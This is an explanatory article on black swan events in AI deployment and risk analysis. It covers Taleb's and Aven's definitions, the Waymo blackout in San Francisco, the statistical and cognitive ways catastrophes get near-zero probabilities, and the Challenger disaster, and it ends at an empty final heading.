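# Black swan events in AI deployment: unforeseen catastrophes, near-zero probabilities and the limits of safety testing

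## What a black swan is and how it differs from other rare events

A black swan is a high-impact event that someone left out of their picture of the world or considered almost impossible. The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb gave the term its present meaning in *The Black Swan* (2007), a book largely about finance and history. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, have since adopted the term more narrowly for catastrophes that an AI system, or the people responsible for it, did not allow for when they put the system to use. Such catastrophes make it hard to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, because much of the evidence comes from tests, and people write tests for situations they have thought of.

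The phrase "black swan" is much older than Taleb's theory. The Roman poet Juvenal wrote of a bird as rare as a black swan, and Europeans used the expression for things that could not exist until Dutch sailors saw black swans in Western Australia in 1697. Philosophers later used the story as an example in logic, since a single black swan refutes the rule that all swans are white, even if millions of white swans seemed to confirm it. Taleb kept the term but shifted the focus from whether exceptions exist to how much damage or benefit they bring.

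### Taleb's three marks and the turkey

In the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb gives a black swan three attributes. It is an outlier, in that "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people construct explanations that make it look predictable. Taleb's examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet, so a black swan in his sense can be welcome.

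*The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) illustrates the first attribute with a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. Each feeding adds to the statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare, so its confidence is highest on the evening before day 1,001, when the farmer kills it. The turkey's data are accurate, but it wrongly assumes that the process behind the first 1,000 days will also produce the next one.

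The butcher had seen the same thousand days and was not surprised. In his technical book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb therefore calls the event a black swan for the turkey and a white swan for the butcher. A footnote in *On the Plumage of Birds* makes the same point about the attacks of 11 September 2001, which surprised the victims but not the perpetrators. Taleb thinks the worst misreading of his work is to look for an "objective" black swan that every observer would recognise as one.

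### The definition in AI safety

In *Position*, a paper on how AI systems might become safer through exposure to shocks, Jin and Lee (2025) define black swans as catastrophes that fall outside a system's current model and are "assigned near-zero probability or insufficient negative cost". Here, a model is any representation of the world that guides decisions, such as equations, learned expectations or the assumptions in a planning document.

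Unlike Taleb's definition, Jin and Lee's leaves out beneficial surprises and doesn't require that people explain the event afterwards. Omitting that requirement makes sense for engineers, since nobody can check before release how people will talk about a disaster. Their definition also covers events whose probability developers estimate correctly but whose harm they misjudge. For example, a developer may know quite accurately how often its driverless cars will stop in the road, but count every stop as a small nuisance, when a stop in front of a fire engine can lead to deaths. Usage in the field varies. Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) describes black swans as "essentially unpredictable unknowns", which would exclude the misjudged stop.

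The model at fault in a black swan may be the AI system's own, since a planner that predicts the results of its actions can predict them wrongly. It may also be that of the developers, who chose the training data and the tests. Jin and Lee allow for both, and write of the beliefs of a research group, a company or a whole community as well as those of the artificial agent. A regulator also has a model, reflected in the scenarios for which it requires evidence before granting a permit. These models can fail separately. For example, a car may respond exactly as its makers intended to a situation whose consequences they misjudged, and a regulator may approve the car because the application form had no question about that situation. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal model of misperception to argue that a black swan can occur without the world changing first.

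### Event spaces, probabilities, tails and tests

An event space is the list of outcomes that an analysis considers possible. For a car approaching a traffic light, a designer might list green, amber, red, "dark" for a light without power, and "something else" as a catch-all. An outcome without its own entry gets no probability of its own.

Probability is commonly read either as the share of cases in which an event would occur if the same trial were repeated forever (the frequentist reading) or as a degree of belief. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a report on offshore safety, prefers degrees of belief and explains them with an urn: an analyst who gives a large gas leak a probability of 5% considers it as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 5 red balls and 95 of other colours. The analyst's background knowledge may be good or poor, and the probability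 alone doesn't show which. Most people would give heads a probability of 50% for an ordinary coin, but also for a coin they have never seen that might be abnormal. Similarly, "near-zero probability" in the definition of a black swan describes what somebody believed, without indicating how well founded the belief was.

A rare event also becomes more likely as the number of chances for it grows. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association points out that an accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 at one installation has a yearly probability of about 1 in 100 across a hundred similar ones. The same arithmetic applies to a fleet of cars or a million copies of a computer program, provided the copies fail independently.

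The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the rarest and largest outcomes lie. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* illustrates the difference between thin and heavy tails with two people picked at random. If their heights add up to 4.1 metres, the likeliest split is 2.05 metres each. If their fortunes add up to $36 million, the likeliest split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. Heights roughly follow a bell curve, on which the probability of exceeding the average by more than three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) is 0.00135. Two such excesses in a row have a probability of about 1.8 in a million, compared with about 1 in a billion for a single excess of six standard deviations, so a very large total almost always comes from several moderately large parts. Wealth is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extremes make up much of the total. Where losses behave like wealth,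 one event can exceed all previous recorded losses combined. Taleb adds that heavy tails make black swans more consequential but not more frequent.

Pre-deployment testing means running a system on a chosen set of situations before release and counting its failures. The set stands in for the deployment distribution, the mix of situations the system will encounter in real use. Even after testing a self-driving car at a thousand single dark traffic lights, a developer knows very little about how it will behave when all the lights in a district go dark together. Jin and Lee object that most work on robustness treats it as a property to check once, against a fixed benchmark, before deployment.

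### Aven's three kinds

"Outside the model" can mean several things. The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven, a key contributor to the oil industry's report, separated them. For Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, a black swan is an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs, and it belongs to one of these kinds:

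- **Unknown unknowns**, of which nobody knew. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association gives the example of a new type of virus.
- **Unknown knowns**, of which others knew and the analysts did not. In the association's example John drinks every day from a container of water, and one day it holds poison. The possibility never crossed his mind, though plenty of people could have told him about it.
- **Dismissed events**, which the analysts listed and then judged too improbable to matter. Suppose that a careful analysis of John's container names a certain poison and excludes it by a physical argument. The argument assumes conditions that do not hold on the day, and the poison is there.

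Aven separates these kinds of black swan because they need different measures. Asking more people helps against unknown knowns. If one analyst dismissed an event as too unlikely, a second can challenge the assumption behind that judgment. Neither measure helps much against unknown unknowns.

Some events are hard to classify. Until about 1960, specialists accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air, and they had experiments to support them. But the experiments used too little gas, and later trials with larger volumes showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode outdoors. Nobody had known of the danger, but people had evidently thought of it and tested it, and the whole profession had ruled it out. It seems better to call such an explosion a dismissed event than an unknown unknown.

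Some scholars would reserve the term for the first item on Aven's list. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and the risk/uncertainty distinction*, start from former US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "unknown unknowns" and study possibilities that are never imagined, so no one can assign them even a tiny probability. *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* (2018) defines a black swan as an event that the decision maker could not have considered at all. This definition is tidy but fits AI deployment poorly, because it excludes dismissed events and unknown knowns, the kinds that somebody could still catch before release. Jin and Lee's wording covers all of Aven's kinds if "near-zero" is read to include cases where nobody assigned a probability.

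### Neighbouring ideas

A grey swan is a rare, severe event that people know is possible but have not prepared for. Taleb uses the term slightly differently in the glossary of his book, applying it to events such as earthquakes and stock market crashes, which people can partly take into account but whose properties they cannot calculate precisely. Under both definitions, the event space includes grey swans.

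*Quantifying the Unexpected* (2022), a statistical study, classifies events by size. It calls an event a white swan if it is smaller than the largest of its type so far, a grey swan if it breaks that record but stays below the upper limit estimated from earlier events, and a black swan if it exceeds that limit. Of ten famous cases, four qualified as black swans: the First World War, the attacks of 11 September, the career of the footballer Lionel Messi, and the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 981 in March 1974. The rule's advantage is that two people with the same data will agree. But it needs a long series of comparable events and a single number to measure them by, and it identifies only events of surprising size. The 1974 crash qualified for its size, although every airline already knew that airliners crash. A new technology may fail in new ways, so there may be no earlier series from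 which to estimate the limit.

Some rare events are unlikely outcomes from a distribution that experts know well. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association gives the example of a "perfect storm", a term taken from the film about a fishing boat lost in the Atlantic. A storm from the United States, a cold front from the north and the remains of a tropical storm met at sea. The combination was very rare, but meteorologists understand each component and can estimate how often they will coincide. Offshore engineers use such estimates to decide how high a wave a platform must survive, and accept that a higher one may come. The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell wrote in a 2012 article that perfect storms come mostly from randomness, in conjunctions of known events, and black swans from a lack of fundamental knowledge.

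Whether an accident combines several failures does not by itself determine whether it is a black swan. The Norwegian report treats the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig as a black swan, although any risk analysis for a well would obviously include a blowout. The crew misjudged the results of pressure tests and missed signs in the data that fluid was entering the well. The diverter then failed to divert the gas, and a valve that should have cut and sealed the pipe did not seal it. Nobody had data on how often these failures occur together. The failures also had people and organisation in common, so multiplying their separate probabilities would have given a figure that was far too low.

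In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex and tightly coupled that small failures will sooner or later combine in ways operators cannot follow in time. He called these accidents "normal" because such systems can be expected to produce accidents of some sort. A normal accident can therefore be a black swan for operators who never imagined that particular sequence of failures, but not for Perrow, who would expect some accident from the system.

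Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes, proposed the concept of "dragon kings" partly as an answer to Taleb. These are events too large to fit the statistical distribution of smaller events of the same kind, because an additional mechanism, such as a feedback loop, has amplified them. One of his examples is Paris, which is far larger than the pattern of other French cities would suggest. Sornette holds that the additional mechanism often produces warning signs, so some dragon kings are predictable. A dragon king is still a black swan to an analyst who doesn't know about the mechanism, because whether an event is a black swan depends on what someone believed beforehand.

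In machine learning, an out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which developers trained the system. Systems receive such inputs constantly, and most do no harm. A system can also cause a catastrophe when every input looks familiar, if its developers underestimated the harm a routine action could do. Out-of-distribution inputs and black swans overlap when an unfamiliar input leads to a disaster that no one allowed for.

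### Questions for sorting a case

Most of these distinctions come down to a few questions, best taken in order.

1. Whose model is under discussion, and on what date?
2. Was the harm catastrophic? If it was not, the event may be a surprise, but it is not a black swan.
3. Did the event have its own entry in that party's event space? If it did not, it is an unknown known where others were aware of it, and an unknown unknown where nobody was.
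4. If it had an entry, were the probability and the cost reasonable on the evidence of the time? A near-zero probability that rests on a weak assumption, or a cost set far too low, makes a black swan. A small probability with good data behind it makes a rare draw or a perfect storm.
5. If the estimates were reasonable, had the party prepared? If not, the event is a grey swan.

"Normal accident", "dragon king" and "out-of-distribution" describe how an event came about, and are compatible with almost any set of answers.

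### Covid-19

In 2020 commentators called the Covid-19 pandemic a black swan, a grey swan and a white swan. Taleb called it a white swan because he held that a global pandemic was certain to come eventually. *Computer-Suported Risk Identification for the Holistic Management of Risks* (2015) quotes his example of a white swan from an interview, in which a line of heavy trucks is approaching a weak bridge and the collapse is only a matter of time.

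The Norwegian report can give a new type of virus as its example of an unknown unknown because the label depends on how specifically one describes the event. Nobody had listed the particular virus that causes Covid-19 before it appeared, but many people had listed "a pandemic of a new respiratory virus". In 2018 the World Health Organization had included "Disease X", a placeholder for a pathogen not yet known, among its research priorities. Changing the level of detail can make any event foreseeable or unforeseeable, so the label is useful only once someone fixes the description. A reasonable choice is the level at which people decide on precautions. This favours the coarser description of the pandemic, because stocks of masks and plans for crowded hospitals do not depend on the genome of the virus.

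How Covid-19 is classified depends largely on whose expectations are considered. It was a grey swan for a government that had a pandemic on its risk register but let its stockpiles run down, and an unknown known for a restaurant owner whose business plan did not allow for months of compulsory closure. Taleb called it a white swan, which is right for him and for anyone else who had treated a pandemic as a matter of time.

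### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

The second case concerns a deployed AI system, Waymo's driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. The cars had a rule to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car would first request confirmation from a human on Waymo's remote assistance team and wait for the answer before going.

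This worked for several hours. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that the first lights failed at about noon and the cars had no notable trouble. At around 5 p.m. requests rose well above the usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, and they logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The company cautions that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement from the days after the outage, adds that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

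The city's account is less favorable to Waymo. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports from a March 2026 hearing that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The authority also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

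On the morning of the outage, Waymo's event space included a dark traffic light, and the company had a sensible response to one. Its plans did not handle a very large number of dark lights at once, with hundreds of cars relying on one pool of human helpers. Waymo explains that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early deployment, and that they had been effective in smaller outages. This resembles the turkey's reasoning on a modest scale, because Waymo relied on a genuine record that came from a smaller fleet and shorter blackouts. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. If he is right, tests of the driving software alone could have gone perfectly and still missed the problem.

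The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, calls the conditions unusual "but still foreseeable". He notes that a federal advisory committee had recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies" in late 2024, and that he and Matt Wansley had called for planning that covers lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. So this was not an unknown unknown. It could have been an unknown known or a dismissed event, because nobody outside Waymo can see whether its staff considered a city-wide blackout and set it aside. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, which would help show what peak they had planned for.

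The San Francisco outage was not severe enough to be a true black swan. An ambulance 40 minutes late is serious, but the evening was not a catastrophe. It is more useful as a warning of how one could happen. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen cars after an earthquake, flood or fire, and notes that this outage also knocked out cellular networks. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators would be "derelict" if, after a bungled response to a blackout, they did not require some proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Since December 2025, neither Waymo nor California has been able to call a mass stall unforeseen, so if an earthquake causes one and they are unprepared, it will be a grey swan.

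Waymo's repairs were specific to the blackout. The company's filing mentions an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Eleven months later, in November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Floods and blackouts are different problems for a car, so the two incidents are only weak evidence of a pattern, but they may illustrate Taleb's complaint that people "learn the precise, not the general". His example is the Maginot Line, which the French built along the route of the previous German invasion.

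### Does a relative label excuse negligence?

If an event is a black swan only relative to an observer, any company can make its accidents seem like black swans by not looking for hazards. The fewer hazards it lists, the more of its accidents will fall "outside the model". In one practical case, Waymo told the utilities commission that the outage had been a "novel challenge", and said in the same document that it raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking to address.

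Calling an event a black swan describes what a party believed, but blame depends on what the party should have believed. Courts deciding negligence consider what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so a defendant gains nothing by having foreseen less. Aven's scheme makes this distinction easier to see. If an accident was an unknown known, the knowledge existed but the analysts lacked it, which sounds more like an accusation than a defence. If it was a dismissed event, someone decided at a particular time to dismiss it. Only an unknown unknown comes close to an excuse, and *Black swan*, the Association of Corporate Treasurers' guide for finance staff, rejects even that. The guide doesn't accept black swans as an excuse for being unprepared, whether for foreseeable events or for black swans themselves, since one can strengthen a bridge without knowing which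 truck will come.

The objection is partly right, because outsiders can apply the distinction only if they know what was on a company's list, and companies have little reason to show them. After an accident, outsiders can't tell "we never thought of it" from "we thought of it and decided it was too unlikely", and the first usually makes the company look better. If the company had filed a dated, written event space with a regulator before deployment, the regulator could check which statement was true. The regulator could also spot missing entries while there was still time to ask about them.

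## How a possible catastrophe is given a probability near zero

A list of hazards that a company files with a regulator would probably contain some very small probabilities. Such numbers can be right. For example, anyone can use a lottery's rules to calculate the chance that a ticket wins. But no such rules exist for a disaster that has never happened, so someone has to calculate its probability from assumptions or judge it. Six common ways of doing this can result in a probability near zero for an event that is quite possible.

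### Leaving the event off the list

Engineers often use a fault tree to estimate how likely a failure is. The tree is a diagram that starts from the failure and branches into its causes. A cause without a branch adds nothing to the estimate unless the person using the tree allows for it under a heading such as "all other problems". In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a 1978 experiment in which they tested whether people make that allowance.

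Researchers showed students a tree of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how many of every 100 delayed trips each cause would account for. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a catch-all. Other students saw a tree with three of the named branches removed, and were warned that the remaining categories probably didn't cover everything. If these students had noticed what was missing, their estimate for the catch-all would have equalled the full-tree group's total for the catch-all and the three deleted branches. The researchers later repeated the test with car mechanics.

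| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | none | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | none | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

When some causes were left off the list, the 29 students should have moved 39 percentage points into the catch-all category, but they moved only about 6. Most of the remainder went to causes still listed, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved 15.5 of the 38 points they should have. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students, which seems harsh given these figures. The groups of mechanics were small, and the researchers compared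 guesses with other guesses, not with garage records. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew the subject better corrected more for the omissions, though still not fully.

In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree judged starting failures less likely overall, which is more worrying for safety than the distorted shares. The original paper, *Fault Trees* by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, also reports that people thought a cause more important when the diagram split it into two branches, so the layout of a tree can affect a risk estimate even when nothing is missing.

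The designers of the DC-10 airliner made a much more serious omission. According to Slovic and colleagues, they had not realised that a sudden loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Turkish Airlines Flight 981, which crashed in 1974, was a DC-10 that lost a cargo door in flight. Sometimes nobody draws a tree. When Slovic and colleagues wrote, engineers did not usually calculate a failure probability for a new dam, although about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir first filled.

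### Treating safeguards as independent

Suppose a disaster can happen only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, meaning one failure doesn't make the others more likely, the probability that all three fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. But if a single event, such as a power cut, could disable all three, and its probability is 1 in 10,000, then the probability that all three fail is also about 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times higher.

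Most testing of the individual safeguards would miss such a common cause, because it would raise each one's failure rate only from 10 to about 11 in 10,000. If engineers made each safeguard ten times more reliable, the calculation that assumes independence would give one in a trillion, but the real risk would still be about 1 in 10,000.

In 1975, a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. Slovic and colleagues explain that the designers had intended the systems to be independent but had not kept their electrical cables apart.

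AI developers also rely on several layers of protection, known as defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always coincide. They then checked seven real techniques, such as training a model on human feedback, against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't show how close real systems come to either extreme.

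When one AI model checks another, measurements suggest that it is a poor assumption to treat their errors as independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Consulting more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, because models that erred usually chose the same wrong answer. Developers also can't count on better models to make errors more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models overlapped more. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*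 (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

All of this concerns questions with known answers, and safeguards against a catastrophe may fail differently. But a developer who multiplies the error rates of two AI checkers is assuming that their errors are independent, and needs evidence for that.

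### Fitting a curve with a thin tail

An analyst with plenty of data on ordinary days and none on disasters can fit a curve to that data and read the probability of a disaster off the curve's far end. The data determine the curve's centre and width, but how fast the probability falls beyond the data depends on the formula the analyst chose.

In August 2007 the investment bank Goldman Sachs announced that one of its hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. Its chief financial officer, David Viniar, said that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean events that should happen once in 100,000 years. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated what a bell curve actually implies ("sigma" is the symbol for a standard deviation):

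| Size of loss | Expected on a bell curve |
|---|---|
| 2 sigma or more | one trading day in 44 |
| 3 sigma or more | one trading day in 741 |
| 5 sigma or more | once in about 14,000 years |
| 7 sigma or more | once in about 3 billion years |
| 25 sigma or more | once in about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

The last figure has 136 digits. The universe is less than 14 billion years old, and even an 8-sigma loss should take far longer than that to occur.

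Several such days in one week are stronger evidence that the bell curve is wrong than that someone was unlucky. Taleb makes this argument in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners excused the loss as a "10 sigma" event. Suppose an observer is almost certain that the bell curve is right, and gives a one in a million chance to an alternative under which a 10 sigma loss has a daily probability of 1 in 10,000. Under the bell curve, the daily probability is about 8 in 10²⁴. After a single such loss, the alternative is more than ten trillion times as likely as the bell curve.

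Whether allowing for heavier tails makes a practical difference depends on the curve. Dowd and colleagues say in a footnote that it would not, since a probability of 10⁻³⁶ is as good as 10⁻¹³⁶. But on a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavier-tailed curve that analysts often use for market returns, a 25-sigma loss has a daily probability of about 1 in 74,000, or once in roughly 300 years. A run of such losses would still be strange, but a bank could plan for one. The standard deviation may also have been underestimated, because later movements look enormous when it is estimated from a few calm months.

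A model can give a crash a probability near zero even when the crash is in the data used to fit it. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a bell curve to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from 2015 to 2022, and obtains a standard deviation of 1.187%. On 16 March 2020, within that period, the index fell by almost 13%, or about 11 standard deviations. The fitted curve gives such a day a probability below 1 in 10²⁷, because one extreme day among two thousand barely changes the width of the curve.

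### Learning from an uneventful record

How seriously people take a rare danger depends partly on whether they know of it from a description, such as a leaflet that gives the odds, or only from their own experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked, seeing one outcome per press, before they chose a button to play for real money.

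One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who had read the odds, 64% preferred the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had sampled. The groups also differed when the rare event was a gain. Offered a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points or a 25% chance of winning 3, 64% of the readers chose the chance of winning 32, compared with 12% of the samplers. People thus gave rare events too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they had to learn them by sampling.

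Small samples explain at least part of this. The median participant pressed the two buttons 15 times in total. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 10%. In the experiment, 78% of the samplers saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Other researchers suggested that this sampling error accounted for the whole effect, in which case a longer record would remove it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people also give too little weight to the rare events they have seen.

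The dispute matters less for catastrophes than it might seem. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of up to 20% as rare, and nobody has enough experience to learn how often much rarer dangers occur. An event with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each trial has a 99.9% chance of not occurring in a thousand trials. The geographer Robert Kates, in a study of flood plains quoted by Slovic and colleagues, found that people seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about, and had trouble imagining floods that had never occurred.

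The two ways of learning can also lead people with the same facts to disagree. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine after which about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure. Parents read that figure, while a doctor may know it equally well but may never have seen a case. Similarly, engineers who have watched an AI agent work for months without incident may disagree with critics who have read a description of how it could cause a disaster. If the experiments are a guide, the engineers will worry too little and the critics too much.

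### Rounding small numbers down to zero

Analysts often ignore any risk below a fixed limit, called a *de minimis* threshold. One in a million is a familiar value. Slovic and colleagues reproduce a list of activities that raise a person's chance of dying in a given year by that amount, including travelling 300 miles by car and eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter, which can contain a substance that causes liver cancer. Few people would want a regulator to investigate these, and a company that studied every hazard this small would have little time for larger ones.

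It is a mistake to apply the threshold to the probability and ignore the stakes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) contrasts a one in a million chance of a house fire with a one in a million chance of a billion deaths. The fire risk needs no further study, but the other risk amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

Whether a danger counts as negligible also depends on how the analyst divides it. If the threshold is one in a million, an analyst who checks a thousand different hazards one at a time, each with a probability just under that, will dismiss them all, even though their combined probability is nearly 1 in 1,000. The result can change, too, when risk is measured per year instead of per use. A one in ten million chance of a serious accident per use falls below the threshold, but an AI product with a billion uses a year would cause about 100 such accidents annually.

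Software sometimes rounds a tiny probability to zero even when no one has chosen a threshold. When Dowd and colleagues tried to calculate the probability of a 9-sigma loss, a standard MATLAB function returned exactly zero, so they had to write their own.

Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If that figure is right, the risk would pass any sensible safety threshold, even with everyone's life at stake. But the paper argues that the chance of an error in the estimate must be far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

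### Trusting the argument behind the number

Ord and colleagues turn this complaint into a formula. When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the probability on the condition that its own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", and read the vertical bar as "given that". Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

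Suppose that the argument looks very solid, so that the chance of a serious flaw is only 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that a catastrophe would be unlikely even if there were a flaw, again with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The formula gives:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The reader of the report should therefore put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change even if the analysts refined their work until the claimed risk was one in a trillion.

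An estimate that 1 in 1,000 such arguments is flawed may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong 1% to 2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill. People's sense of certainty is also unreliable. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues report, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were wrong 10% of the time.

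Even the 25-sigma paper contains an error. Its table correctly gives the daily probability as 3.057 × 10⁻¹³⁶ per cent, but the text omits "per cent", which makes the event a hundred times more likely. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion. A modelling error had far worse consequences in the Castle Bravo nuclear test on 1 March 1954. American scientists had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

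The other number in the second term, the risk if the argument is flawed, is much harder to defend. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it for the collider, and one of their examples shows why it could be very small. The safety case for an earlier American collider relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Moon or the visible stars, and it led to a bound of about two in a billion per year on one kind of disaster. The machine had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument overlooked a bias: nobody could observe a universe in which their own planet had been destroyed. They corrected for it and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion survived the flaw. If the risk given a flaw is one in a million, the formula raises a claimed risk of one in a billion to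 only two in a billion.

So the formula gives a good reason to distrust a tiny probability, but not a reliable replacement for it. Ord and colleagues recommend adding arguments that do not depend on the first. The later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. As with safeguards, the benefit depends on whether the arguments are independent.

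### The space shuttle Challenger

Several of these mistakes preceded the breakup of the space shuttle Challenger shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, which killed its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) that working engineers at NASA put the probability of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

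A better estimate was available from earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that would destroy Challenger. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 of those flights. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

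The fatal fault was in the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the rockets. Hot gas had eroded these rings on earlier flights, and officials took the shuttles' safe return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. Officials also relied on a formula fitted to past erosion, but the measurements ranged from half to twice what the formula predicted, and nobody understood why erosion varied between flights.

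Some engineers also gave low estimates. For the risk of failure in the shuttle's main engines, Feynman records estimates of 1 in 300 from NASA's engineers and 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer's engineers. The shuttle's later record was closer to the higher estimates. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles. The working engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 implies one or two losses in that many flights. On the managers' estimate, the chance of two or more was about one in a million.

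In Aven's scheme, the Challenger disaster was a dismissed event rather than an unknown unknown, because the engineers had considered the loss of a shuttle and the managers had estimated its probability.

### Cromwell's rule

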